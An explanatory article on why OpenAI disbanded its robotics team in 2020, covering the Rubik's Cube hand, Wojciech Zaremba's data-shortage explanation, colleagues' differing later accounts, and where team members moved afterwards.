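# The disbanding of OpenAI's robotics team and Wojciech Zaremba's explanation

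## What was OpenAI's robotics team, and how did its closure become known?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, had a robotics research team for about four years. The team was best known for a robot hand that could sometimes solve a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI decided to stop the work in October 2020. The public found out in mid-2021, after the team's head, Wojciech Zaremba, mentioned on a podcast that he had disbanded it.

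Zaremba is a co-founder of OpenAI. A speaker's biography from the publisher O'Reilly lists a doctorate from New York University and a year at each of two corporate AI labs, Google Brain and Facebook AI Research. According to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), he moved in March 2026 to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, to lead its work on AI resilience.

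OpenAI's robotics work goes back to a list of four technical goals that OpenAI (2016) published in its first year. One goal was to buy an off-the-shelf robot and supply learning algorithms that would let it do basic housework. The founders who signed the list also wanted each project to yield general learning methods. From the start, robotics was a means to OpenAI's larger aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

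The team's main tool was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts to increase that score. This takes an enormous number of tries, and real robots are slow and fragile, so the team had its systems practise in simulation, where they could generate experience using only computing time. Such data comes from the system's own actions rather than from records of what people did. No simulation matches the real world exactly, so a skill that works in simulation can fail outside it. Domain randomisation addresses this by randomly varying the simulation's physics and appearance, so that the skill has to work under many conditions, one of which is, with luck, close enough to the real world.

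Two other training methods, pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), are relevant to the closure. Pre-training is a first stage in which a system learns from a large body of existing data, for example by predicting the next word of text, before anyone teaches it a specific task. OpenAI used pre-training to build GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In RLHF, people say which of a system's outputs they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

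### A hand trained in simulation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Robotics*, an interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent, research lead Peter Welinder said the team's first robot was an arm with a two-finger gripper. The researchers screwed it to the floor and had it stack blocks, but even picking up a block proved hard. They then asked specialists at a robotics conference what would impress them most. The recurring answers were robots with many joints and tasks that involve touching and moving objects. A five-fingered hand presents both challenges. The researchers chose the Rubik's Cube because it was the most complicated thing they could think of to put in the hand. Welinder said the best size for such a team was 10 to 20 people.

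Work on the Rubik's Cube began in May 2017, and by July the system could solve it in simulation. Welinder recalled expecting the physical hand to need about another month, but it took two years. At the start of training, a network drives every motor at full speed in all directions. This could leave a finger hanging loose within an hour, and the team could then wait a month for repairs. As late as July 2018, the real hand could only turn a block. Even that surprised some roboticists. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT told MIT Technology Review (*A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*) that she would not have imagined it could work.

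The full result came in October 2019, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). Existing software worked out which moves would solve the cube, so the neural networks did not have to learn this. One network estimated the cube's position from three cameras. A second network, which had a form of memory, moved the hand's 20 motorised joints to carry out one step at a time, either turning the top face by a quarter or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. In training, the second network earned reward for getting closer to completing each step and a bonus of 5 for completing it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

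The randomisation was now automated. Previously, the researchers had chosen by hand how widely to vary friction, weight and other settings, which took months of tuning. The new program started with a single simulated environment whose settings matched measurements of the real hand. It picked one setting, moved it to one end of its current range and scored the network there. The range widened if the average score exceeded an upper threshold and shrank if it fell below a lower one, so the task grew harder as the network improved. By the end of training, gravity in the simulation ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8), and the length of the cube's edges ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

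The effect of randomisation was clearest in the camera network. Without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images, too large an error to be useful. Randomisation raised the simulation error to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real images to 7.8 degrees.

Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and it added up to roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. That total includes training done while the researchers were still changing the simulation and the design of the network, so training the final version from scratch might have needed less.

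Akkaya and colleagues measured success rates by giving each network ten trials on the real hand, using the same randomly chosen scramble each time. To save labour, they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is just as difficult as solving it. The full sequence had 43 steps (26 face rotations and 17 flips). A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on a step.

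The best network completed at least half of the sequence in six trials out of ten and all of it in two, which are the 60% and 20% that later accounts repeat. Completing half corresponds to solving a cube that needs 15 face rotations. Completing all of it corresponds to solving one that needs 26, the most any position can require, so the 20% figure describes close to the worst case. Both figures come from a modified cube with sensors inside that reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to read the faces from cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), gave the two percentages without stating that condition. Ten trials is a small sample, but the improvement was real, since a comparison network that used the older, hand-tuned randomisation averaged fewer than two steps before failing.

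The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had occurred in training. The hand could still make several turns and flips, though the researchers did not measure how often.

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "excited to push forward in this direction" and invited people to apply for jobs. After the result, Welinder said the team believed in its approach more strongly than ever. OpenAI decided to stop the work one year after the announcement.

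### From the decision to the news

The October 2020 date comes from a single statement. In July 2021, the technology site VentureBeat quoted an unnamed OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had decided "last October" against further robotics research and would "refocus the team on other projects". In January 2021, between the decision and this statement, the team posted a new paper on a way for simulated robots to find their own practice tasks. Team member Lilian Weng's page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists Zaremba and Welinder among the paper's fifteen authors. Research papers often appear months after the work, so this does not contradict the October date, but anyone who followed the team through its publications would have thought it was still active.

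Zaremba disclosed the closure almost in passing on Gradient Dissent, a podcast of Weights & Biases, whose software the robotics team used to track its experiments. The host, Lukas Biewald, released the episode on 3 June 2021, and most of its 44 minutes covered the founding of OpenAI, the risks of AI, the absence of aliens, and machine consciousness. About 19 minutes in, Biewald asked why Zaremba had chosen to work on robotics. Zaremba answered that OpenAI had recently changed its focus and that he had disbanded the team. Biewald was plainly surprised. The show notes for the episode, *What Could Make AI Conscious?* (Biewald, 2021), do not mention a closure, although they describe Zaremba's role in the past tense ("was also Head of Robotics").

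Nobody in the press picked this up for six weeks. VentureBeat ran the story on 16 July 2021, with long quotations from the podcast and the spokesperson's statement, and it also proposed a commercial motive of its own. Most of what other outlets then wrote came from that article, from the podcast, or from both, and they chose differently:

- Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021) reproduced parts of the VentureBeat article on 19 July, including the October date and the spokesperson's reason.
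- Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, credited VentureBeat with the discovery in the trade publication The Robot Report on 20 July, but went back to the podcast for the quotations. Oitzman wrote that OpenAI had "recently" disbanded the team, left out the spokesperson, and gave space to Zaremba's hope that powerful video models might one day make robotics easier.
- *Bye Bye Bots*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, combined Zaremba's point about data with the spokesperson's about RLHF and attributed each correctly. It credited Zaremba with revealing the October date, however, and that had come from the spokesperson.
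- Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did OpenAI Disband Its Robotics Team?* reported data and pre-training as the reasons, again without the spokesperson and without the October date.

VentureBeat returned to the subject on 23 July with *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021), which attributed the closure "in part" to the difficulty of collecting data and connected it to a dispute among researchers over whether robots should learn in simulation or from the real world. Julian Togelius of New York University argued in the article that physical robots are a poor way to do reinforcement learning, since they are slow, expensive and prone to break, and that the future belonged to simulation. His argument has limited bearing on OpenAI's decision, because the team had trained its networks in simulation all along and Zaremba had come to doubt how far self-generated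 data would take him. Ted Xiao, a scientist in Google's robotics division, said that leaving physical machines need not end OpenAI's interest in robots, because more capable general systems could later be applied to them.

Readers who learned of the closure in July 2021 could easily think it had happened that month, particularly if their source said "recently". Some of that confusion has lasted. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, reported that OpenAI was hiring for robotics again and dated the closure to 2021 in the headline and opening sentence, but to 2020 two sentences later. The closure became public in 2021, but the company's own statement supports only 2020 as the year it happened.

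### The wordings in circulation

Most readers saw only a few quoted sentences of Zaremba's explanation, and the wording varies between sources. The podcast's transcript, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*, carries a warning that an outside service produced it and that it may contain inaccuracies. Zaremba was also speaking off the cuff, and some editors tidied up what he said.

In the most important sentence of the transcript, Zaremba says that "we can make or check on the progress" whenever there is access to data, which makes little sense. VentureBeat has "make a gigantic progress", which makes sense and sounds similar enough to explain the transcriber's mistake.

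The next sentence is garbled in both versions. According to the transcript, Zaremba said, "I kept all our machinery unsupervised, reinforcement learning, they work extremely well". VentureBeat kept the odd opening and added words in brackets, so that the team appears to have kept its machinery unsupervised by *using* reinforcement learning. Given the plural "they" in the transcript, Zaremba was probably listing two kinds of method, unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled data, as in the pre-training of GPT-3) and reinforcement learning, and saying that both work well when data is plentiful. If so, the sentence does not describe how the robotics team operated. This reading is a guess from the grammar, but VentureBeat's version is also an editor's reconstruction and is too uncertain to support an argument.

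A third difference concerns what might have saved the team. In the transcript, Zaremba says OpenAI would have continued if it were a robotics company or if its mission were different. VentureBeat punctuates his words so that the different mission would result from being a robotics company. This matters little, because in both versions the obstacle is OpenAI's mission and Zaremba still believes in the team's approach.

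Analytics India Magazine changed Zaremba's words more. In the transcript, he says the team had expected to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". The magazine split this statement in two, so self-generated data became something the team had, and readers could no longer see that Zaremba was giving up an expectation. It also reported him as saying that building robots takes a great deal of computing power, but in the transcript he said that video models need far more computing power than text models.

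The transcript and VentureBeat agree on the main points. A lack of data was holding robotics back, while other fields had plenty. The decision was hard for Zaremba but best for the company. The team had bet on self-generated data and reinforcement learning, but Zaremba now thought that pre-training could supply what he called "IQ points" a hundred times more cheaply.

### Who gave which reason

Zaremba and the spokesperson gave different reasons for the closure, in statements made at least six weeks apart. VentureBeat printed the statements one after the other, so they are easy to mistake for a single official explanation.

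The spokesperson credited the robotics work with advancing reinforcement learning, then said that other approaches, with RLHF as the only example, "lead to faster progress in our reinforcement learning research". This is a fairly narrow claim that robotics was a slower way to make progress in one branch of research. The spokesperson did not mention a shortage of data.

Zaremba's answer on the podcast was about data and pre-training. When Biewald asked what pre-training was, Zaremba explained it using GPT-3 and added that robotics had never had that kind of data. He did not mention RLHF as a reason for the closure. Elsewhere in the Gradient Dissent interview, he discussed human feedback as safety research into how to tell a model that one summary of a text is good and another bad. He said this work had turned out to make the models more capable, which is close to the spokesperson's point,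 but he never connected it with robotics.

The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI applied RLHF to language models that were already pre-trained, so moving people from robot hands to language models would have been consistent with both reasons. However, neither Zaremba nor the spokesperson made that connection publicly, and an article that attributes the RLHF reason to Zaremba is mistaken, because the spokesperson gave it.

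Zaremba and the spokesperson also differ on who made the decision. Zaremba said "I disbanded the robotics team" and described moments of sadness over it, while the spokesperson said "we decided". Zaremba headed the team and had co-founded the company, so the two statements may not conflict. Neither cited the cost of robots or pressure to earn money.

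## Why did OpenAI give up robotics research?

The main reason Zaremba gave was that robotics had too little data. His team lacked data from outside the simulator, above all recordings of robots doing useful things in the real world. In simulation, its system had practised for the equivalent of 13,000 years and could have continued for as long as OpenAI paid for the computers. The shortage of real-world data became decisive only after OpenAI saw how much its language models gained from text, a comparable record of human activity.

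### The bet on practice

When OpenAI began its robotics work, the best argument for it was reinforcement learning's success in games. In his August 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Zaremba cited AlphaGo, the program with which the AI lab DeepMind beat the best human Go players, and OpenAI's own player of the video game Dota 2 as evidence that reinforcement learning could solve complicated problems. He wondered whether the same method could train machines to do arbitrary tasks in the physical world.

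A system learning Dota 2 practises in the real game, so everything it learns still applies against a human opponent. But for robots, Zaremba said, there was "essentially no data" from the real world, and his team's models needed a great deal of it. The team had therefore turned to simulation and domain randomisation.

In Y Combinator's *How To Build The AGI Future*, Bob McGrew, who worked on the robot hand and later became OpenAI's chief research officer, described a further hope that the system might generalise beyond its narrow task if the simulated environments were complicated enough. This hope connected the work with a plastic cube to AGI. Without it, the hand was only an impressive piece of engineering, and OpenAI did not want to make robot hands.

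The hope came true only in part. The network could still turn a cube with the glove on or the fingers tied, but it did not learn other tasks, such as folding a shirt or opening a jar.

### Cheaper "IQ points"

Pre-training changed Zaremba's mind. He said on Gradient Dissent that pre-training gives a language model an internal representation of its material, which lets the model solve many tasks "off the bat". Training on text had given GPT-3 the kind of breadth that the robotics team had hoped to get from varied simulations.

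Learning from rewards takes more training than learning to predict text because the network learns less at a time. An untrained network controlling a robot hand moves the fingers at random. The reward doesn't indicate what the network should have done instead, so it has to find a useful movement by chance before it can learn to repeat it. A network learning to predict text receives the correct answer at every word. The text also contains facts, arguments and instructions that people have already worked out, so the network doesn't have to rediscover them by trial and error.

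Zaremba's "100X cheaper IQ points" is a figure of speech. No IQ test applies to both a robot hand and GPT-3, and Zaremba mentioned no experiment or budget behind the factor of 100. To measure it, researchers would have to bring two systems to the same level at the same task, one with pre-training and one without, and compare the costs. Still, Zaremba had managed both kinds of project and thought the gap was very large.

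Zaremba still saw a role for reinforcement learning. He added that other techniques might follow pre-training, which suggests first acquiring general ability from readily available data and then improving it by practice, rather than trying to do everything by practice as the robotics team had.

It could not adopt the new order because there was nothing to pre-train on. People write text and code for their own purposes, so that data exists whether or not anyone wants to train a model. Zaremba told Fridman that it also has the right point of view, since code records what a programmer did from the programmer's own perspective. The equivalent for a robot would be a record of what it sensed and how it moved while solving problems. He said progress would be very easy with "gigabytes" of such data. An hour of high-definition video can fill more than a gigabyte, so he was probably speaking loosely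 about the amount.

Zaremba pointed out that Tesla, by contrast, gathers data from people who drive its cars. It can do so because the owners want to get somewhere, whereas nobody had a reason to spend the day steering a robot hand.

These points applied to OpenAI in particular. Zaremba thought a robotics company would have carried on. Such a company has to solve robotics even if text is easier. OpenAI wanted AGI and could choose where to start, and Zaremba thought the robotics work lacked some of the components it needed for AGI. He was arguing about priorities, not concluding that learning in simulation had failed.

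### Too many problems at once

Zaremba named several obstacles besides the missing data, though he did not present all of them as reasons for the closure. Some came up when Biewald asked how soon robotics would advance, and others when Fridman asked what had been hardest about the cube. On Gradient Dissent, he drew the general lesson that robotics had a few issues at once and that it was better to pursue fields with only one or two. He said OpenAI had started all sorts of projects in its early days, before it was clear what it wanted to build, and had narrowed its focus as this became clearer.

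The robots were one of these issues. Zaremba told Fridman that they need maintenance, and that it is hard to replicate them a million times or to replay an event exactly. By contrast, a researcher can copy a simulation in seconds and rerun it from the same starting point.

Gathering 13,000 years of experience on 100 real robots would have taken OpenAI 130 years, even if the robots never stopped or broke. To finish in one year, it would have needed 13,000 robots. Zaremba guessed that robotic arms and hands cost tens of thousands of dollars or perhaps $100,000. At the higher price, the robots would have cost $1.3 billion, not including repairs.

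A real fleet would have needed less practice than the calculation suggests. Much of the simulated practice was spent learning to cope with physics that varied far more than it does in reality, and a system trained on real hands could have skipped that part. It could also have learned from human demonstrations. But even if real experience were a hundred times as valuable as simulated experience, 100 robots would still have needed more than a year of perfect operation to master one toy.

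Processing speed caused another kind of trouble. At one point a colleague's model was much better than the others at solving the cube, and the team could not work out why. The model itself was the same, but he was running it from his own laptop, which had a faster processor and so reduced the delay between what the system sensed and what the hand did.

If a slightly slower computer could spoil the result, a much larger network would have been even harder to use. Zaremba wanted "insanely huge" models with more time to think, and he said he would ultimately like to build a system whose answers were worth a five-minute wait. A robot hand can't wait that long to respond when a cube slips. OpenAI was getting its best results in language from larger and larger networks, which were poorly suited to controlling robots.

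Zaremba thought video might offer a way around the data shortage. A model that understood video as well as GPT-3 understood text would have a lot of common sense about the physical world, and he thought it would be much easier to train such a model to handle objects. The trouble was how much computing power this would take.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, has to do far more work to process ten frames of video than ten words of text. Researchers often feed images to a transformer by cutting them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A frame 256 pixels wide and 256 high yields 256 patches, so ten frames yield 2,560. At 30 frames a second, those frames cover a third of a second. A language model takes in ten words as roughly 13 pieces, so the video is nearly 200 times as long. Part of a transformer's work is to compare every piece with every other, and the number of comparisons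 grows with the square of the length, from 169 for the words to about 6.6 million for the video.

Engineers can reduce the processing load by skipping or compressing frames, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. But this similarity also means that learning from video takes a lot of computation, since most patches add little information to the previous frame. Zaremba noted that a single word, by contrast, conveys a lot of information in a few bits.

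### What his colleagues said later

Three other senior figures have since discussed the robotics work, but all of them spoke after ChatGPT had made OpenAI's focus on language look like an obvious choice, so hindsight may have influenced their memories. Zaremba's first interview came out about eight months after the decision and well over a year before ChatGPT, which is a good reason to give his account more weight.

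Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, gave the explanation closest to Zaremba's. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that leaving robotics had been right, because most progress came from combining computing power with data and "there was no path to data on robotics". He said that even 100 robots would have been a giant operation and would not have produced much data. By the arithmetic above, they would have produced at most 100 years of experience in a year, less than one per cent of what the simulator had supplied.

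Sutskever also gave an organisational reason. To stay in the field, OpenAI would have had to become a robotics company, with a very large group of people building and maintaining robots. By 2023 he thought there was now a path for a company willing to build thousands or even hundreds of thousands of robots, have them do slightly useful work, train on the data and repeat. But the company would need to "really love robots" and accept physical and logistical problems that software does not have.

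Zaremba and Sutskever agree about the data and about what kind of company the work required, but they seem to disagree about simulation. When Sutskever said there had been "no path forward", he was counting only data from physical robots. Zaremba had spent years generating data in simulation and still thought the approach was sound. If simulation could have helped the team make much more progress, the shortage of real data made robotics slow and unattractive for OpenAI, but not impossible. Sutskever therefore claimed more than Zaremba did, and neither offered evidence that would settle the disagreement.

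Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Bill Gates a different explanation. They recorded their conversation before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and Gates released it in January 2024. Wallstreetcn's *全文来了!当比尔·盖茨对话奥特曼* (2024) includes the English transcript. "We started robots too early", Altman said, and the project was "hard for the wrong reasons". He said the team was dealing with bad simulators and breaking tendons (the cords that pull a robot hand's fingers), which didn't help with the difficult parts of machine-learning research. OpenAI also came to believe that it needed "intelligence and cognition" first and could work out how to adapt them to the physical world later.

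Altman complained that talented people were spending their time on repairs, such as fixing broken tendons, that taught them nothing about intelligence. This would have been a reason to stop even if good data had been available. He did not mention a shortage of data, though his complaint about simulators overlaps with it because the team's data came from the simulator.

Altman also said that OpenAI had put the project "on hold" and had always planned to return to it. In 2021, both Zaremba and the spokesperson had said the work was ending, and neither had mentioned a return. By the time Altman spoke to Gates, OpenAI had begun to invest in robotics companies, which was more consistent with a pause than a closure. He may still be right about what OpenAI's leaders intended, but the 2021 statements do not show it.

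McGrew's account is the hardest to reconcile with Altman's. In the Y Combinator interview, he said the Dota 2 project had strengthened OpenAI's belief that a network would learn and generalise if it received enormous amounts of experience. The robotics team then made this the key idea for the hand. After the success of GPT-1, its first GPT language model, OpenAI applied lessons from both projects to later GPT models: train at larger scale, use very diverse data and look for generalisation. On this account, robotics did help with the difficult parts of the research. Zaremba likewise said the work had yielded plenty of insights for other projects.

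Both accounts could be true of different periods. The team may have learned its most general lessons early and then spent a long time on tendons, cameras and delays. The two years between solving the cube in simulation and solving it with the physical hand fit this reading. But McGrew had worked on the project, which gave him some reason to remember the useful part, while Altman was defending the decision to end it and had some reason to remember the frustrating part.

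In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 interview, McGrew described what had been missing, though he did not say directly why the work stopped. He said language models now let people describe a task to a robot easily, and strong vision systems give it a head start on tasks in general, whereas his team "spent years solving one specific problem". This supports Altman's view that cognition had to come first. It also fits Zaremba's argument, because both missing parts come from pre-training on large bodies of data.

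### Was it about money?

None of these men said that OpenAI dropped robotics to earn money. VentureBeat raised the possibility in its July 2021 article, writing that the move "might be a reflection of the economic realities" facing the company. It offered evidence about both the robotics industry and OpenAI's business.

The robotics industry had a poor record. Rethink Robotics, which made industrial robots, had closed after failing to find a buyer, and Honda had retired its humanoid robot Asimo. Google had bought Boston Dynamics and sold it to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which was in turn selling a controlling stake to Hyundai, although the $1.1 billion Hyundai agreed to pay makes it hard to call the company a failure. These examples show that robots are a difficult product, but OpenAI had only a small research group and did not have to run a factory or find customers for its robot hand.

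The evidence about OpenAI itself is stronger. Microsoft had invested $1 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to license some of its technology to Microsoft in return. GPT-3 had become a product that tens of thousands of developers were using in more than 300 apps by the time of the article, while OpenAI's robotics work had produced nothing comparable.

VentureBeat placed Microsoft's investment "roughly a year ago", but Microsoft had announced it in July 2019, two years before the article. OpenAI was still recruiting when it presented the Rubik's Cube result three months after that announcement, so Microsoft's money did not lead to an immediate retreat from robotics. The exclusive licence for GPT-3 fits the timing better, because Microsoft announced it towards the end of 2020, around the time of the decision. The figures for GPT-3's use are from 2021, so OpenAI could not have known them when it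 made the decision.

There are other signs that OpenAI was concerned about money. The journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews, wrote in MIT Technology Review in February 2020 of "mounting pressure for ever more funding", a passage reproduced in the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. In the conversation with Gates that Wallstreetcn reprinted, Altman said that Silicon Valley's investors would not have supported OpenAI at the level it needed because it had to spend so much on research before it had a product. He also said that the first product took four and a half years to launch, which puts the launch in the middle of 2020, months before OpenAI stopped the robotics work. This evidence makes a commercial motive plausible but does not connect it with robotics.

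Zaremba spoke openly about the commercial side of AI. In the same Gradient Dissent interview, he said that AI might become a multi-trillion-dollar industry, and he described GPT-3 as a lower-stakes way to learn how systems fail before OpenAI deploys AGI. He also told Fridman that a household robot would have to cost about $1,000 before any family could buy it. Yet he did not mention revenue when he explained why he had disbanded his team. This counts a little against the commercial explanation, though an executive might leave revenue out of a friendly interview.

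McGrew's remark to Sequoia Capital looks like a direct reply. "We didn't pursue it for commercial motives", he said, and he called the work a demonstration of the power of machine learning. In 2016, when he was thinking of starting a robotics company, he had taught a robot to play checkers and concluded that commercial use was a long way off. But he was explaining why OpenAI took up robotics, and it could have ended the work for a different reason. If OpenAI was short of money in 2020, a project that was never meant to earn any would have been an obvious one to cut.

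One problem with the commercial reading is that it mixes up cost and revenue. Cost was certainly part of the decision. Zaremba spoke of cheaper "IQ points", and Sutskever objected to how large an operation robots would require. But even a laboratory with no interest in profit would have to decide whether its researchers and computers should go to a robotic hand or a language model. The idea that OpenAI also wanted those researchers to build something it could sell rests on the timing of the GPT-3 deals and the general pressure for funds. Nobody who took part in the decision has confirmed it in these interviews.

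## Where did the team's members go?

OpenAI did not publish a list of the robotics researchers' new jobs, but interviews and later papers show where some of them went. Of the 25 people who wrote the 2019 Rubik's Cube paper or the team's January 2021 paper, at least 11 later contributed to OpenAI's work on language models.

### Lilian Weng

Weng's move is the best documented because she described it herself in OpenAI's *The power of continuous learning* (2022), a December interview. She spent her first two and a half years at the company on the robotics team, and from the beginning of 2021 she led a group called Applied AI Research. *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, dates her arrival to around 2018, so she probably left robotics between the middle of 2020 and the start of 2021. That range is consistent with a decision in October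 2020 but too wide to confirm it.

She called the cube project "tremendously exciting, challenging, and emotional". Her next job, in Applied AI Research, had little in common with it. That group worked out how to use large language models, and the projects she was proudest of there dealt with harmful output. Her team built tests of how readily a pre-trained model generates hateful, sexual or violent text. It also drew up a detailed taxonomy of unwanted content and trained a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to detect such content and give the reason. When OpenAI's image generator DALL·E drew only women as nurses and only white people as professors, she and her colleagues designed a way to reduce the bias and had people check the results.

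*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022), which Weng co-wrote, describes what appears to be the same classifier. It covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some kinds of harmful text are rare, so a random sample contains few examples for people to label. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which they used the model to help choose what people should label next. They also had to write labelling instructions and check the quality of the labels. Weng's robotics team could generate as many examples of dropped cubes as it wanted in simulation, but her new team depended on real text and people's judgements of it.

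*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also lists Weng, last among its 25 authors. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, so a search program can match a question with a relevant passage even if the two share few words. The researchers started with GPT models for text and Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model, for code. They then trained these models on pairs of texts that people had already written for other purposes, such as neighbouring passages on the internet, or a piece of code and the description its programmer had written at the top.

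The model was trained to make the embeddings of each pair similar and those of all other combinations dissimilar. The smallest version trained on 12,288 pairs at a time, so each passage had one correct match and 12,287 incorrect ones. Nobody had to label the pairs, so they were the kind of ready-made data that Zaremba had lacked in robotics. On a search test covering 4 million passages, the largest version scored 23.4% higher than the previous best method that used no labels, but the models did worse than earlier ones at rating how similar two sentences are.

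According to Huxiu, Weng brought together OpenAI's Safety Systems team after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. She was vice-president of research and safety when she announced her resignation in November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* mentioned her in an account of safety-minded employees leaving the company, but Huxiu reported that she wanted to explore something new and did not disagree with OpenAI's direction.

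Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* recounts that in February 2025 she joined Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in founding Thinking Machines Lab. She left in late July 2026, writing that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". OpenAI confirmed within about two days that she was returning. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) both cite reporting by the news site The Information that she would work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build better ones.

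### Zaremba, McGrew, Welinder and Tworek

By August 2021, ten months after the decision, Zaremba was running OpenAI's language and code generation teams, the part of the company with the most data. Lex Fridman introduced him as their head on his podcast and listed GPT-3, Codex and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, as his projects.

Zaremba has since left research management for grant-making. When he moved to the OpenAI Foundation in March 2026, Fortune (2026) described him as one of a handful of co-founders still working for OpenAI. A few months later, he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. He also wrote that OpenAI's early team had expected the benefits of AI to depend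 mainly on solving the technical alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and that he and his colleagues now consider this only part of the task. This is at least the second early OpenAI belief he has publicly revised, after the one about self-generated data.

Bob McGrew seems to have turned to language models before the robotics team closed. He told Sequoia Capital about sitting in a room with Sutskever and others in 2020, looking at GPT-3, which they had trained but not yet released. GPT-3 came out in the middle of that year, months before the October decision. McGrew recalled that the next steps were already fairly obvious to them. They would do more pre-training, add images and other media, and eventually build a model that could use a computer. They were also starting to experiment with letting a model do more computing before it answered. He was speaking five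 years later, and people tend to remember successful plans as clearer than they were, but he did not mention robots, which suggests that robotics had little place in the thinking of OpenAI's research leaders by 2020. McGrew left OpenAI in late 2024, at about the same time as Murati, according to Neowin.

Papers also link Peter Welinder and Jerry Tworek to OpenAI's work on Codex and embeddings. Welinder, the robotics research lead, signed the team's January 2021 paper. That July he signed *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, and in January 2022 he signed the embeddings paper. Tworek had worked on the Rubik's Cube but did not sign the team's January 2021 paper. He is the second of 58 authors listed on the Codex paper, and he also signed the embeddings paper.

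### Comparing the author lists

Author lists are a better guide to who was on OpenAI's robotics team than they are for most research groups. McGrew told Y Combinator that OpenAI decided early on to be generous about putting everybody's name on a paper. To avoid fights over who came first, the robotics researchers asked others to cite their work as "OpenAI". The Rubik's Cube paper lists its 18 authors alphabetically, and the January 2021 paper lists its 15 in random order. Eight people are on both lists: Ilge Akkaya, Alex Paino, Arthur Petron, Matthias Plappert, Welinder, Weng, Qiming Yuan and Zaremba.

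*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, January 2021) describes an attempt to train a single network to carry out any task a person might set a robot arm at a table. The researchers trained two networks, Alice and Bob, against each other in simulation. Alice moved objects around, and Bob then had to reproduce the result from the original layout. Alice earned 5 points when Bob failed, which pushed it towards harder layouts. Every layout was possible, because Alice had just produced it with the same kind of arm. After a failure, Bob also learned by imitating Alice's trajectory, a recording of what the arm had sensed and done at each step.

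The resulting network could stack blocks and set a table without having trained on either task. For the cube, people had chosen the task and the network had practiced it in simulation. In this project the training process generated the tasks as well, so the team was relying even more on self-generated data. Plappert and colleagues tested the new network only in simulation, so the team had not yet shown that it would work on a real arm.

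The table shows how many of the 25 robotics authors reappear on three later papers.

| Later paper | Authors | From robotics | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (Chen and colleagues, July 2021) | 58 | 9 | McGrew, Paino, Plappert, Henrique Ponde de Oliveira Pinto, Nikolas Tezak, Tworek, Welinder, Yuan, Zaremba |
| Embeddings (Neelakantan and colleagues, January 2022) | 25 | 6 | Tezak, Tworek, Welinder, Weng, Tao Xu, Yuan |
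| Content moderation (Markov and colleagues, August 2022) | 8 | 1 | Weng |

Some people signed more than one paper, so the three papers account for 11 of the 25. The robotics researchers were more important to Codex than their share of the names, nine out of 58, suggests. Six names at the top of the list have an asterisk, which usually marks a leading contributor, and three of them are Tworek, Yuan and Ponde de Oliveira Pinto. Xu, who had worked on Alice and Bob, was joint first author of the embeddings paper.

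Eight of the 15 people credited on the January 2021 paper also co-wrote at least one of the later ones. This supports the OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company would refocus the team on other projects. It can't show whether many of them moved to RLHF, the spokesperson's one example of a faster approach, because none of the three papers is mainly about RLHF.

The lists also suggest that the move to language started before the October 2020 decision to close the team. McGrew, Tezak and Tworek signed the 2019 paper and the Codex paper but not the robotics paper in between. OpenAI was generous with authorship, so their absence probably means they had stopped working with the robotics team by the time it was developing Alice and Bob.

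Authorship shows that someone contributed to a paper, but it is weaker evidence of where they worked than a job title. The Codex paper lists Dario Amodei as an author, although he had already left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic. OpenAI also credits authors generously, so some contributions may have been small.

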